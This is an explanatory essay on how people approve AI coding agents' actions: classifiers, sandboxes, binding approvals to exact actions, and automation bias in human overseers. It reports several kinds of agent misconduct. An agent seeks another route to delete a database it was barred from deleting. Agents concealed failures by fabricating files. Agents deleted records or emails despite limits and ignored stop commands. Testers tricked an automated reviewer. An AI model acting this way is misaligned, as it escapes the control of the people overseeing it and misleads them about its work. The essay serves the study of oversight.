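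Amazon also layers its controls, according to The Next Web, with fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of privileges for each agent, and narrower policies generated for each task. Brandwine found that bans alone can fail. An agent upgrading a database may decide to delete and recreate it, and if it lacks permission to delete the database, it looks for another way to do the same thing. Amazon got much better results when it told the agent why the action was off limits, for instance because it would disrupt customers. Claude Code and Codex both return a reason with each refusal.

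Brandwine's arrangement also provides the accountability that some people want from human approval. Each Amazon agent has its own identity, so the log records that an agent did something "on behalf of Eric" instead of attributing the action to Eric. The person who deployed the agent remains responsible for an outage it causes, whether or not anyone approved the command. Unlike an approval prompt, however, holding that person responsible doesn't give anyone a chance to refuse the command before it runs.

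The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts do not produce safe behaviour but would rather restrict agents than trust a classifier. His August 2026 blog post gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download "model files" before running the tests. The download is a malicious program that steals data, but the command looks like ordinary preparation to a classifier. In November, Willison's *External sandboxes for coding agents* (2026) presented three prototypes that run every command from the agents Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a sandbox with access only to chosen folders and network hosts. The malicious program could still run there, but it could read only those folders and send data only to those hosts.

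Sandboxes take work to maintain, because each new tool needs its own settings and many tasks need the network. They may also cover less than users assume. The one built into Claude Code applies only to shell commands and the processes they start, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. The agent's file-editing tools and its connections to outside services run outside it. Companies can cover some of these gaps with rules on the tool calls themselves, though a rule protects only against what its author thought to forbid. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a tool that uses automated reasoning, a method based on formal logic, to block calls that violate a company's policies.

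### What "the classifier allowed it" means

People could also read too much into an automated approval. "Allowed" in an auto mode session can mean that the action matched a rule, that it was an edit inside the project, or that the classifier found no reason to block it. None of these shows that the work is correct. The classifier never checks edits inside the project, so an agent can fill it with faulty code without being blocked.

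The online shop would still have been at risk. By default, auto mode blocks production deployments that nobody requested, so it might well have stopped the second agent. But if the engineer had explicitly asked for the change to go live, the classifier could have allowed it, and the invoicing program would not have appeared in either the request or the database commands. The phrase "passed automated safety review" in a release note would then sound even more reassuring than "human reviewed", although nobody had looked at the change.

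Both companies warn against relying too heavily on their automated reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", and that testers had tricked it into approving commands. They add that it offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do the damage inside the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A developer can follow that advice only by noticing that such a change is coming, which is harder after leaving an agent alone for hours.

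After a series of outages, Amazon itself began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. This does not contradict Brandwine outright, since a finished code change deserves more thought than a single command and comes up less often. But if AI helps with most changes, the senior engineers could soon face the same flood of requests.

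An automated reviewer might not have prevented the outages either. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed bad advice an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A classifier that checks only an agent's actions can't block an action that a person takes on the agent's advice.

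## The case for binding each approval to what it covers

Suppose an agent is tidying up a program, and the developer has unfinished edits in a notes file in the same project. The agent asks to run `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves the changes selected so far under the label "wip", and the developer approves. But the project has a hook, a script that Git runs automatically before each commit, and this hook selects every changed file. The notes go into the commit even though the developer read the request and the agent ran the command unaltered.

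In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested this case in Claude Code. A rule that allowed only that exact command stood in for the developer's approval while the agent worked on an ordinary task. The approved command put the notes in the commit in 9 of 20 runs, or 45%. With so few runs, the true rate for this set-up could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66%. In ten other runs, the agent tried a narrower command that looked more careful, such as one that named only the program file, but Claude Code refused it because the text did not match the rule. In the last run, the agent never tried to commit.

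The 45% does not measure how often this happens in real projects. Wang planted the hook, tested one coding agent with one model, and found that every session had also loaded a summary of an earlier session. The result also depends on Wang's assumptions that an approval covers only what the text of the command names or directly produces, and that the approver has not read the hook. A developer who knows about the hook might say that approving a commit includes whatever the hook does. Wang's assumptions seem fair for someone who answers a prompt in a few seconds, but Wang did not ask developers whether they agree.

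More attention would not have helped the developer, because the request contained nothing about the notes. An automated reviewer that received only the command would have had the same problem. Advocates of binding conclude that the record is at fault because it does not specify exactly what the person approved. They propose tying each approval to one exact action or version, so that it cannot count for another.

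### From a command to its effects

Zhang and colleagues explain how a record comes to omit an effect by separating three things that people tend to confuse: the approved command, the workflow it starts, and the effects of that workflow. A command to install software packages may start scripts that the packages' authors wrote. A command to build a program runs whatever build script the project contains. The record usually holds only the command.

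To measure the gap, the researchers sort effects into six kinds:

- starting a process;
- changing a file;
- changing the settings of the session or the computer;
- using the network;
- building or running a container, which packages a program with everything it needs;
- using a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside services.

Let Rep(b) be the kinds of effect listed in an approval record b, and Eff(τ) the kinds that occur in a run τ. There is a coverage gap when some effect in the run is missing from the record:

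Eff(τ) ⊈ Rep(b)

In the Vite installation, for instance, the record covered {process} and the run produced {process, file}. Listing extra effects in the record does not create a gap under this definition. An approval is "closure-bound" if no run that the approved command could lead to has a gap. A single run with an effect missing from the record shows that an approval fails this test, but a run without a gap does not show that it passes, since the next run might behave differently.

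In another case, two coding agents, GitHub Copilot CLI and Qwen Code, each asked to use a documentation tool. The records named the tool but did not mention that using it meant contacting a remote server. That information was available before anyone approved the request, in a 123-byte configuration file in the project.

### Why a rule cannot make up for missing information

A missing effect matters most when it would have changed the decision. To show this, Zhang and colleagues built two projects that use the same command, `npm run build`, and differ only in the build script. Both scripts write a file, but the second then makes a network request. The policy permits writing files and forbids using the network, so only the first build should run. A rule that reads only the command receives the same input each time, so it must treat the two builds alike.

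The paper proves this as a lemma. Let I(b) be everything a rule can read when it decides, let F be the rule, and let q₁ and q₂ be the decisions that the policy requires in two cases. The rule may involve chance, so F gives a probability for each possible decision. If the inputs are identical and the required decisions differ, then:

I(b₁) = I(b₂) and q₁ ≠ q₂ ⟹ F(I(b₁)) = F(I(b₂)) = μ

Here μ is the single set of probabilities that the rule applies in both cases. To be right every time in both, the rule would need μ(q₁) = 1 and μ(q₂) = 1. But q₁ and q₂ are different decisions, so their probabilities can add up to at most 1, and no rule that uses only those inputs can guarantee the right decision in both cases. Adding chance only shifts errors from one case to the other. A rule that allows the build 90% of the time correctly allows the harmless build 90% of the time but also wrongly allows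 the other build 90% of the time.

The lemma applies only when the two builds give the rule identical inputs. I(b) includes everything the rule can read, so the inputs differ if the rule can open the build script. A human reviewer who sees only `npm run build` cannot tell the two builds apart either, however experienced.

A company can then either supply the missing information or accept that the decision is uncertain and act cautiously, by refusing, asking again, assuming every possible effect, or running the command in a sandbox. Supplying more information helps but does not guarantee the right answer. When a check read the build script, it correctly allowed the first build and blocked the second. But when the researchers rewrote the networked script in five ways, the check blocked three versions and let two through.

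### How much the records omit

To find out where the information goes missing, Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approval records with what the commands did when they ran. They counted the records that omitted at least one kind of effect, first using only the record's explicit fields, then adding what the command generally does, and then adding project metadata such as configuration files and build scripts.

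| Information used | All 111 records | 60 purpose-built tests | 40 comparisons across coding agents | 11 runs on public projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit fields only | 40 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Plus the general meaning of the command | 17 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Plus project metadata | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

General knowledge of the command closed 23 of the 40 gaps. For example, anyone who has installed software packages knows that installation writes files, even if that isn't in the approval record. An experienced developer who approves such a command may therefore understand more than the record contains, but a manager or program that reads the record later may not fill in the same details. The two public-project gaps that remained were calls to the documentation tool, and the missing information was in the configuration file.

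The researchers picked workflows that set off further steps, so the counts do not estimate how often approvals fall short in everyday work. The 40 gaps are also not proven failures. Only eight cases had evidence that the command had received permission, and in no case did the evidence link the approval, the exact state of the project and the run tightly enough to meet the paper's own standard. The study shows that records omit effects, but not that anyone would have decided differently.

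### The price of a fuller record

The obvious remedy is to predict the effects before approval and put them in the record. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that does this by reading a project's files and storing its prediction with the request. They tested it on 18 workflows from projects new to the program, 17 of which ran. Records based on the command alone omitted ten effects, but records with the predictions added omitted only three, all of them changes to files.

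With the fuller record, the tested policy requested another approval in 17 of the 18 cases. In nine of them, the run had no kind of effect beyond those the command already implied. Asking that often adds to approval fatigue, so people may read the fuller record less carefully.

A more selective rule that asked only when the prediction added an effect or raised a warning would have asked in seven of the 18 cases. But it would not have asked in two of the seven cases where the command-only record was missing something. The researchers tried this rule on results they already had, so it still needs a test on new projects.

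Even a complete list of the six kinds of effect would not have helped the developer with the notes. Any commit changes files, so "file" would be on the list with or without the hook, and the developer needed to know which files. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels cannot express a rule about one particular file. A record that named every file could, but some installations write thousands of them, and few people would read the list.

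### What exactly an approval must fix

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives two conditions an approval must meet to protect anyone. The agent must be unable to produce the approval, even if somebody has taken control of the agent, and the approval must be bound to exactly the action that runs. The conditions are meant to stop attackers from faking an approval or misusing a real one, but both also matter when nobody is hostile.

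An agent that asks "Shall I continue?" in a chat and interprets the replies itself can mistake a colleague's "yes, good idea" for the owner's consent. The risk of a false approval grows when agents pass messages to one another. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, describes an agent that asks another to issue a refund and adds that a named person approved it. The second agent's only evidence of the approval is that message, and language models sometimes report results that never occurred. Even a real approval may not cover the refund, because agents name their own calls. A person may have approved a call named "refund-81-approved" that only read a file. Ghosh's protocol therefore relies on records that the agent cannot write and separately checks whether the approved call covers the claim.

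The second part of the criterion comes from payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets technical standards for strong customer authentication, in which payers prove who they are in at least two independent ways. Article 5, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, adds a requirement known as dynamic linking:

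- The payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code must be specific to that amount and that payee.
- The code that the payment provider accepts must correspond to the original amount and payee.

If the amount or the payee changes, the code no longer works. A customer who approves a €40 payment to a bicycle shop has not approved €400 to the same shop or €40 to a different one, even if a software error caused the change.

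Dynamic linking protects only the details listed in the rule. *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, a question put to the European Banking Authority, concerns a batch of payments to several payees, where the code must be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. On that wording alone, a code would still be valid if two payees' amounts were swapped, because the total and the payees would be the same.

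### Seven properties

Kodathala and colleagues break their criterion down into seven properties:

1. **Agent independence.** The agent cannot read, forge, answer or reuse the approval, or alter the trusted part of the approval screen.
2. **Effect binding.** The action that runs is the one the person approved, and the person's signature covers it.
3. **Freshness and single use.** The approval expires, and it permits at most one execution.
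4. **Trusted rendering.** Software outside the agent's control composes the request from the action itself. The agent's own explanation appears only in a labelled area, and two different actions never look the same.
5. **Non-repudiation.** An outsider can verify that the person's device signed this particular action.
6. **Scope integrity.** A standing approval covers only actions that match the approved details. The person can leave some details open, such as an amount up to a limit, and the approval has a maximum number of uses and an expiry date.
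7. **Flood resistance.** An agent cannot obtain a "yes" by asking over and over, because the system limits requests, merges duplicates and locks out an agent after repeated refusals.

Dynamic linking corresponds most closely to the second property. The third and sixth govern how long an approval lasts and how far it extends. The fourth and seventh concern the person approving, since even a perfectly bound approval is of little use if the screen is misleading or the person has stopped reading. In their tests, Kodathala and colleagues found that the binding was dependable but the approval screen was fragile.

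Their own system achieves binding in four steps. A gateway on a separate computer converts the proposed call into a standard description, Δ, which includes the tool, its arguments, the targets, the user and the session. The gateway then calculates a digest, h(Δ), a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever any detail changes. The person reviews the action on a phone, which signs a message containing the fingerprint. Finally, the gateway runs the description it stored, not whatever the agent sends next. If the agent resubmits the call with different arguments, the fingerprints do not match and nothing runs. The second property requires that for any action Δ′ that runs under an approval with fingerprint h:

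h(Δ′) = h

The computation takes a few milliseconds, so the person's time is the main cost.

### The gap that exact binding leaves

The description Δ contains the tool call and its arguments, but not Git hooks. An approval could therefore carry a correct fingerprint of `git commit -m "wip"`, permit a single execution, and still let the notes into the commit.

Wang's experiments with a similar safeguard support this. The safeguard is a token that ties each approval to seven fields: the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. Wang replayed the recorded runs to see which actions the token would have stopped.

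The token worked well where one of those fields changed. In one test, the main agent had permission to run a script and handed the job to a subagent, which had no permission of its own. Claude Code let the subagent run the script in 18 of 19 runs, and the token would have stopped all 18. But the number of runs in which the notes ended up in the commit fell only from nine to eight, and the difference was a run in which the agent had added a harmless second command to the approved text. In another test, the agent had permission to run the project's tests, and in all 20 runs the test program read a file the permission did not cover. The token stopped none of these runs.

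Checking whether anything had changed since the approval would not have helped either, because the hook was in place from the start. Wang says the system would have to inspect hooks and scripts before the approval and work out what they will do, but did not try this. Zhang and colleagues' predictions are a step toward this, but they are too coarse to identify a single file.

Strict binding can also block legitimate work. Wang switched the token on in three live runs of the subagent test. It blocked the subagent each time, and no run finished its task. The instructions barred the main agent from running the script itself, so these runs do not show that binding and delegation are incompatible. But Wang has not yet tested whether the token can admit a subagent that has proper permission.

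### Recording what kind of judgement it was

Binding an approval to an action still doesn't show what the person judged. Someone who checks the formulas in a financial report has not agreed to its publication, but a log may record both decisions as "approved". A typed approval records what kind of judgement someone made, who made it, and which version they reviewed.

Liu (2026), in *Beyond Object Validation*, proposes such a record after a release in which every file passed its own checks but the files contradicted one another. The underlying scores added up to 60 points and a failed certificate, while the report announced 100 points and a "Gold Path". Liu's example of a human approval has these fields:

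| Field | Example value | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact reference | report-v3 | Which item the person reviewed |
| Decision type | fidelity review | What kind of judgement the person made |
| Semantic scope | observation | How far the conclusion reaches; here, not as far as a decision about the project |
| Publication scope | artifact | How much the approval covers; here, one item and not the whole release |
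| Approver role | domain reviewer | In what capacity the person judged |
| Artifact hash | a SHA-256 digest | The exact contents of the item |
| Timestamp | 13 July 2026, 14:00 UTC | When the person decided |
| Decision | approve | The answer |

Liu's version of an approval includes the type of decision and two kinds of scope, which a GitHub approval lacks. However, it gives a role instead of the account that GitHub records, and accountability would require both the role and the account.

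The scope fields let software check whether an approval reaches far enough. Liu writes the scope of an approval c as σ_c, a pair made up of its semantic scope and its publication scope, and the scope that an action a needs as σ_a. The approval authorises the action only if the action fits within both parts:

Authorized(c, a) ⟺ σ_a ≼ σ_c

The record in the table could support an observation about one report, but not publishing the release, which needs a wider publication scope. Software also must not reuse an approval of one item or risk for another unless an explicit policy allows it.

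In the online shop, Liu's scheme would have recorded the engineer's click as an acknowledgement of a summary, with a fingerprint of the summary rather than the database change. The deployment agent would have looked for a release approval that matched the change and the live database, found none, and stopped. This assumes somebody had set up the approval types properly and the agent had to check them. Liu presents the scheme as a candidate and has not yet compared it with simpler checks.

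### Approvals that lapse when the work changes

Work often changes after someone approves it. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe how MewDesign, a company that sells an AI design product, deals with this. Its coding agents coordinate through records on GitHub, and people approve plans, test releases and production releases. Each approval is a receipt r with seven fields: the actor, the action, the target, the version, the scope, the time of issue, and whether anyone has already used it. Before an agent acts, software compares the receipt with G, the current state of the project:

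valid(r, G) ⟺ trusted(r.actor) ∧ r.target = target(G) ∧ r.version = H(G) ∧ allowed(r.action, r.scope) ∧ ¬r.consumed ∧ fresh(r, G)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so all six conditions have to hold:

- The approver is on the list of people who may approve.
- The receipt names this work item and this environment, so an approval for testing does not permit a production release.
- The receipt names H(G), the exact latest revision of the code.
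- The action falls within the scope of the receipt.
- Nobody has used the receipt before.
- The receipt has not expired, and no other event has cancelled it.

The third condition ties the receipt to a single version of the work. In one case, a revision had passed its tests, but a review then led to a new commit. The earlier approval and test results immediately stopped counting, so no person or agent had to judge whether the new revision was close enough to the old one. When an agent inspected the new revision, it found that the automatic checks still referred to an earlier state of the project, and it stopped instead of relying on their passing results.

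Ghosh's results show why that matters. The protocol accepted ten of 712 false claims in messages between agents, and all ten rested on stale evidence. The tests had passed, but then the code changed and they failed. So an accurate record of a past event can still mislead someone about the present.

A system can also require an approval to use exact wording. In one MewDesign case, a person replied with the approval phrase plus some extra text, and the system rejected the reply, so the software did not have to interpret whether the extra words were a condition. Work resumed about two hours later, after a reply with the exact phrase.

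The drawback of this strictness is that correcting a typo voids an approval, just as rewriting the payment code does. The evidence for the method is also limited. Pang and colleagues, who all work at MewDesign, report that five pull requests reached the test-release stage and three went ahead. They report only one case where a new commit cancelled an approval. They add that the code could still change between the check and the action.

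### A precise approval of a bad decision

A bound approval can still authorize a bad action. For example, an accounts clerk might approve a payment of €8,200 to a regular supplier for a duplicate invoice that the company has already paid. The amount and the payee are correct, the approval works only once, and the signature is genuine. All seven properties could hold, and the company would still lose the money.

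Kodathala and colleagues call independence from the agent necessary but not sufficient, because a person can approve a harmful action that the screen describes truthfully. Their narrower case for binding is that, without it, even a wise decision offers little protection, because something other than the approved action may happen.

Binding also limits the damage from a bad decision. The clerk's mistake costs one payment, whereas the same mistake in a standing approval for "supplier invoices" could cost one every month. Binding makes mistakes easier to diagnose too. If the harmful effect was in the record, the company should ask why the approver accepted it and what information would have led to a refusal. If the effect was missing, as with the notes file, the company should fix the record, because retraining the approver won't help.

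Precision can make an approval look more reassuring than it is, which is a harder problem for advocates. A signed record with a fingerprint and a list of predicted effects looks like a certificate of safety. Zhang and colleagues warn that incomplete predictions could create false assurance, and their program did miss some effects. The signature proves only that the person's device signed a particular action, not that the person understood it.

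The burden on people is also uncertain. In Kodathala and colleagues' trials with harmless tasks, every design that bound approvals to actions completed all 97 tasks, with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task. That looks manageable compared with Zhang and colleagues' 17 requests in 18 cases. But the requests were answered by simulated approvers, which don't get tired, so the trials can't show how people would cope over a working day.

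MewDesign separates permission from evidence. A valid receipt allows an agent to start a test release, but the release counts as complete only when separate evidence supports each required claim about the same revision. The company adopted part of this rule after its deployment system accepted a request before the running software had changed. An agent must now confirm that the intended version is running and healthy, and no approval can replace that check.

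## The case that approval duties weaken and then blame the overseer

Binding fixes what an approval refers to, but somebody still has to judge the action. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that the job of approving makes people worse at judging. They object that developers build agents for speed and accuracy, tell users to check the results, and do little to keep users able to check them. They do not want to abolish human oversight. Other critics add that when something goes wrong, the approver often takes the blame for a system that other people designed.

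### How approving wears people down

The argument starts with how much an approver has to do at once. Someone using an agent to move a database wants the move finished, but is also supposed to follow the plan, judge each step and foresee side effects, all at the agent's pace.

When decisions feel routine, people judge quickly and automatically, and don't easily switch to deliberate reasoning mid-task. They are also more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A permission prompt normally shows the agent's proposal first.

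Skill declines more slowly. As the agent does more of the work, its user gets less practice and finds it harder to recognise faults. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who oversee agents, said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." Another felt unable to stop using AI tools because competitors were using them. These self-reports don't measure how much skill anyone has lost. Mitchell and colleagues worry most about beginners, who may never acquire the skill.

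Bainbridge (1983) made this argument in *Ironies of Automation*, long before AI agents, about people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machinery and take over in an emergency. But an operator who has only watched for years may no longer be good at running the plant by hand, and an emergency demands more skill than a normal day. The operators of the first automated plants coped because they had once run them manually, experience that later operators would lack. Senior engineers who learned to program before coding agents existed may now be in the same position as those first operators.

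Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. Some employers made operators keep a written log to force them to stay attentive, but, as she notes, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Clicking "approve" on an agent's action takes even less thought than copying a number.

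She also identified a problem that better concentration would not solve. A company automates a decision because a computer can make it faster and take more into account, then asks a person to check that the computer is right. The person cannot repeat the computer's work in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. An engineer with one minute to approve an agent's large code change is in much the same position. The engineer has one advantage over a reactor operator, because code can usually wait while somebody reads it, though whether it does depends on the employer.

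### Careless approvals as training data

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that poor oversight could also make later agents harder to oversee:

1. A tired user approves a plan because the agent's explanation reads well.
2. The developer counts the approval as evidence that the plan was good.
3. Training on such evidence favours whatever wins approval, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
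4. The next user sees less that would prompt a closer look, and approves more readily.

This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer measures approval but wants correct, carefully checked work. In the worst case, a model could learn which failures people tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents have already concealed failures during tests, for instance by fabricating files.

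The full loop remains a hypothesis. There is evidence for parts of it, such as users preferring models that flatter them, but Mitchell and colleagues do not document a case in which careless answers to permission prompts made a later agent harder to oversee. The loop also depends on developers training on approvals or tuning their products to them. A developer that relies on test results or another model's ratings would be less exposed, but would lose human feedback as a way to correct the model.

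### Experiments on people who check machines

Psychologists use "complacency" for when people monitor an automated system less closely because other tasks compete for their attention. "Automation bias" is when people miss problems that the system fails to flag or follow its advice when it is wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and found that they affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. Automation bias also affected teams, so adding a second approver may help less than a company expects.

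The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
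|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures are not estimates of how often radiologists err with a real product.

In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. They could choose whether to look at ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

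Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Misplaced trust may not explain the whole gap, because a doctor who rejected every wrong recommendation could still score below a colleague who had been helped by a correct one. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it made them more careful.

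Doctors in ordinary practice may be less suggestible. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared notes from doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes from doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and there were no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment. This is evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, but it does not show what they would have done if the chatbot had made a dangerous mistake.

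Permission prompts are probably more like repeated alerts than like a quiet control room. Habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal, is a common explanation for why people ignore alerts. Ancker and colleagues (2017), whom Mitchell and colleagues cite, found that clinicians were less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, especially repeats. But the study found no sign that clinicians became less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time, so repetition may matter more than the passage of time.

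Results for security warnings are mixed as well. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a site's encryption certificate, while Firefox users clicked through about a third. In both browsers, users clicked through at most about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. Habituation alone should not produce such large differences between browsers and between kinds of warning.

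### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The blame protects the system's reputation and harms its operator.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the instrument the operators relied on instead misled them into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error". The operators had made the accident worse, but the designers had left out the indicator, and the managers had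 kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Within days of a self-driving Uber car killing a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking had been off. The driver may also have been looking at a phone. Requiring a sign-off could expose drivers to the same blame. In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers "sign off" on each automatic lane change by using the turn signal.

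Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, and she does not think blame always falls on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the story became public, months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are more exposed to blame when the public learns of an accident at once and the operators appear to have had a chance to prevent it. A logged approval makes it look as though they had that chance.

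### When the report ends at "the user approved the action"

Aviation rules show how a safety check can leave a person as the only part of a system that can fail. Under the certification standards Elish describes, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gave the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover the aircraft, the autopilot has still met its standard, even if the sudden handover confused the pilot.

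A company can judge a permission system in the same way. The software displayed a prompt, the user clicked, and the log stored the answer, so every component worked and only the user is left to blame. At the online shop, an investigator could truthfully write that the log shows the engineer's approval and stop there. A useful report would go on to ask:

- What did the engineer see, and did it mention deleting a column?
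- How many other requests did the engineer answer that day?
- Could the engineer have refused or asked for more time without being penalised for delay?
- Who decided that the log would store an acknowledgement as an approval?

The answers could still show that the engineer was careless. They would also lead to the people who designed the log, connected the deployment agent and set the engineer's workload. Retraining the engineer would leave those arrangements in place for the next person.

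Well-known failures of AI agents do not yet offer a clean example. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, discusses three:

- A coding agent from Replit deleted 1,206 executives' records despite the user's written limits.
- An Amazon coding tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage.
- An agent called OpenClaw deleted a Meta researcher's emails although she had told it to wait for her approval, and it ignored her commands to stop.

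No one in these accounts approved the step that did the damage. The claim that people who approve agents' actions become moral crumple zones therefore rests mostly on evidence from older technologies.

Huang adds that such a record could mislead investigators even if it were complete, because people ask an agent for an outcome but approve individual operations, and a series of reasonable operations can end in disaster. An approval log might show "forty-seven green lights" without any sign of where they were leading. Blaming the person who approved the forty-seventh would be arbitrary, since that step may have looked no worse than the others.

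### How a rule can shield a faulty system

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, objects to the rules that create these duties. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies and found two flaws. The policies rely on people to oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they often cannot. The promise of oversight also makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them.

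An agency might hesitate to buy software that often recommends the wrong decision. Requiring an official to approve every recommendation makes the purchase look safer, although the software is no better and the official may rarely overrule it. Green calls this a false sense of security. The approval requirement also gives the agency and the vendor someone else to blame. In Green's example, a wrongful arrest in Detroit followed a mistaken facial recognition match, and the blame shifted to the people who had used the software.

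Supporters of human approval can answer that good laws already demand more than a click, as the GDPR does when it disregards routine approvals. That answer addresses officials who lack authority or do not try, but not trained officials who try and still miss the errors, like many of the doctors and radiologists in the experiments.

Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification. A software company could apply the same idea to agents. Before counting its engineers' approval as a safeguard, it could test whether they catch faulty database changes. If they catch few, the company would need better reviewers, a different safeguard or a less powerful agent.

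### What employers could change

Many of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose concern how employers organise the work. Few have been trialled with people who approve agents' actions.

| Remedy | What it involves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, breaks and shifts | Approvers change tasks, rest, or share long jobs | Mitchell and colleagues report no trial with agents |
| Role separation | The approver does not benefit if the work goes ahead | Mitchell and colleagues report no trial with agents |
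| Practice without AI | Approvers regularly do the underlying work themselves | Bainbridge recommends it for plant operators but reports no trial of it |
| Training in critical evaluation | Approvers learn what errors to expect and when their attention is slipping | It does not prevent automation bias, according to Parasuraman and Manzey |
| Accuracy cues | The screen shows how reliable each recommendation is likely to be | One randomised trial found a benefit |

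*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested accuracy cues on 72 doctors with AI training. The doctors were given six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and the advice on three cases contained serious deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small.

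The rating was an average from three other language models, so the doctors did better partly because more machines had checked the advice. If all the models made the same mistake, the light could be green for a wrong answer and make the doctor more confident in it. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which helped.

Role separation is hard with a coding agent because the person answering the approval prompts is usually the one who wants the task done. A second person would have less reason to approve work carelessly, but would cost more and know less about the task. Changing incentives may be easier. According to Huang, Amazon set engineers a target of using its AI coding tool for at least 80% of their weekly work, weeks before the 13-hour outage. Nobody has shown that the target contributed to the outage, but targets like this reward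 people for using an agent and not for stopping it.

Employers could also check whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or plant known errors to see whether approvers notice. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that employees may adapt to the measure. For example, an engineer judged on review time can leave the review window open while doing something else.

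Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, also describe the standard remedies of training and written procedures as "ironies" in Bainbridge's sense, meaning solutions that make a problem worse. For example, a company might add an item to the approval checklist after each incident, until the list is so long that people tick it without reading. Bainbridge had noticed something similar in plants that trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to think for themselves in situations the instructions didn't cover.

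### Oversight that keeps people attentive

Some people who oversee agents decide sensibly where to spend their attention. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, and used the time they saved for other work. On this view, quickly approving a harmless command is good judgement, not a sign of decline. But others in the study did not notice at the time that they were checking less.

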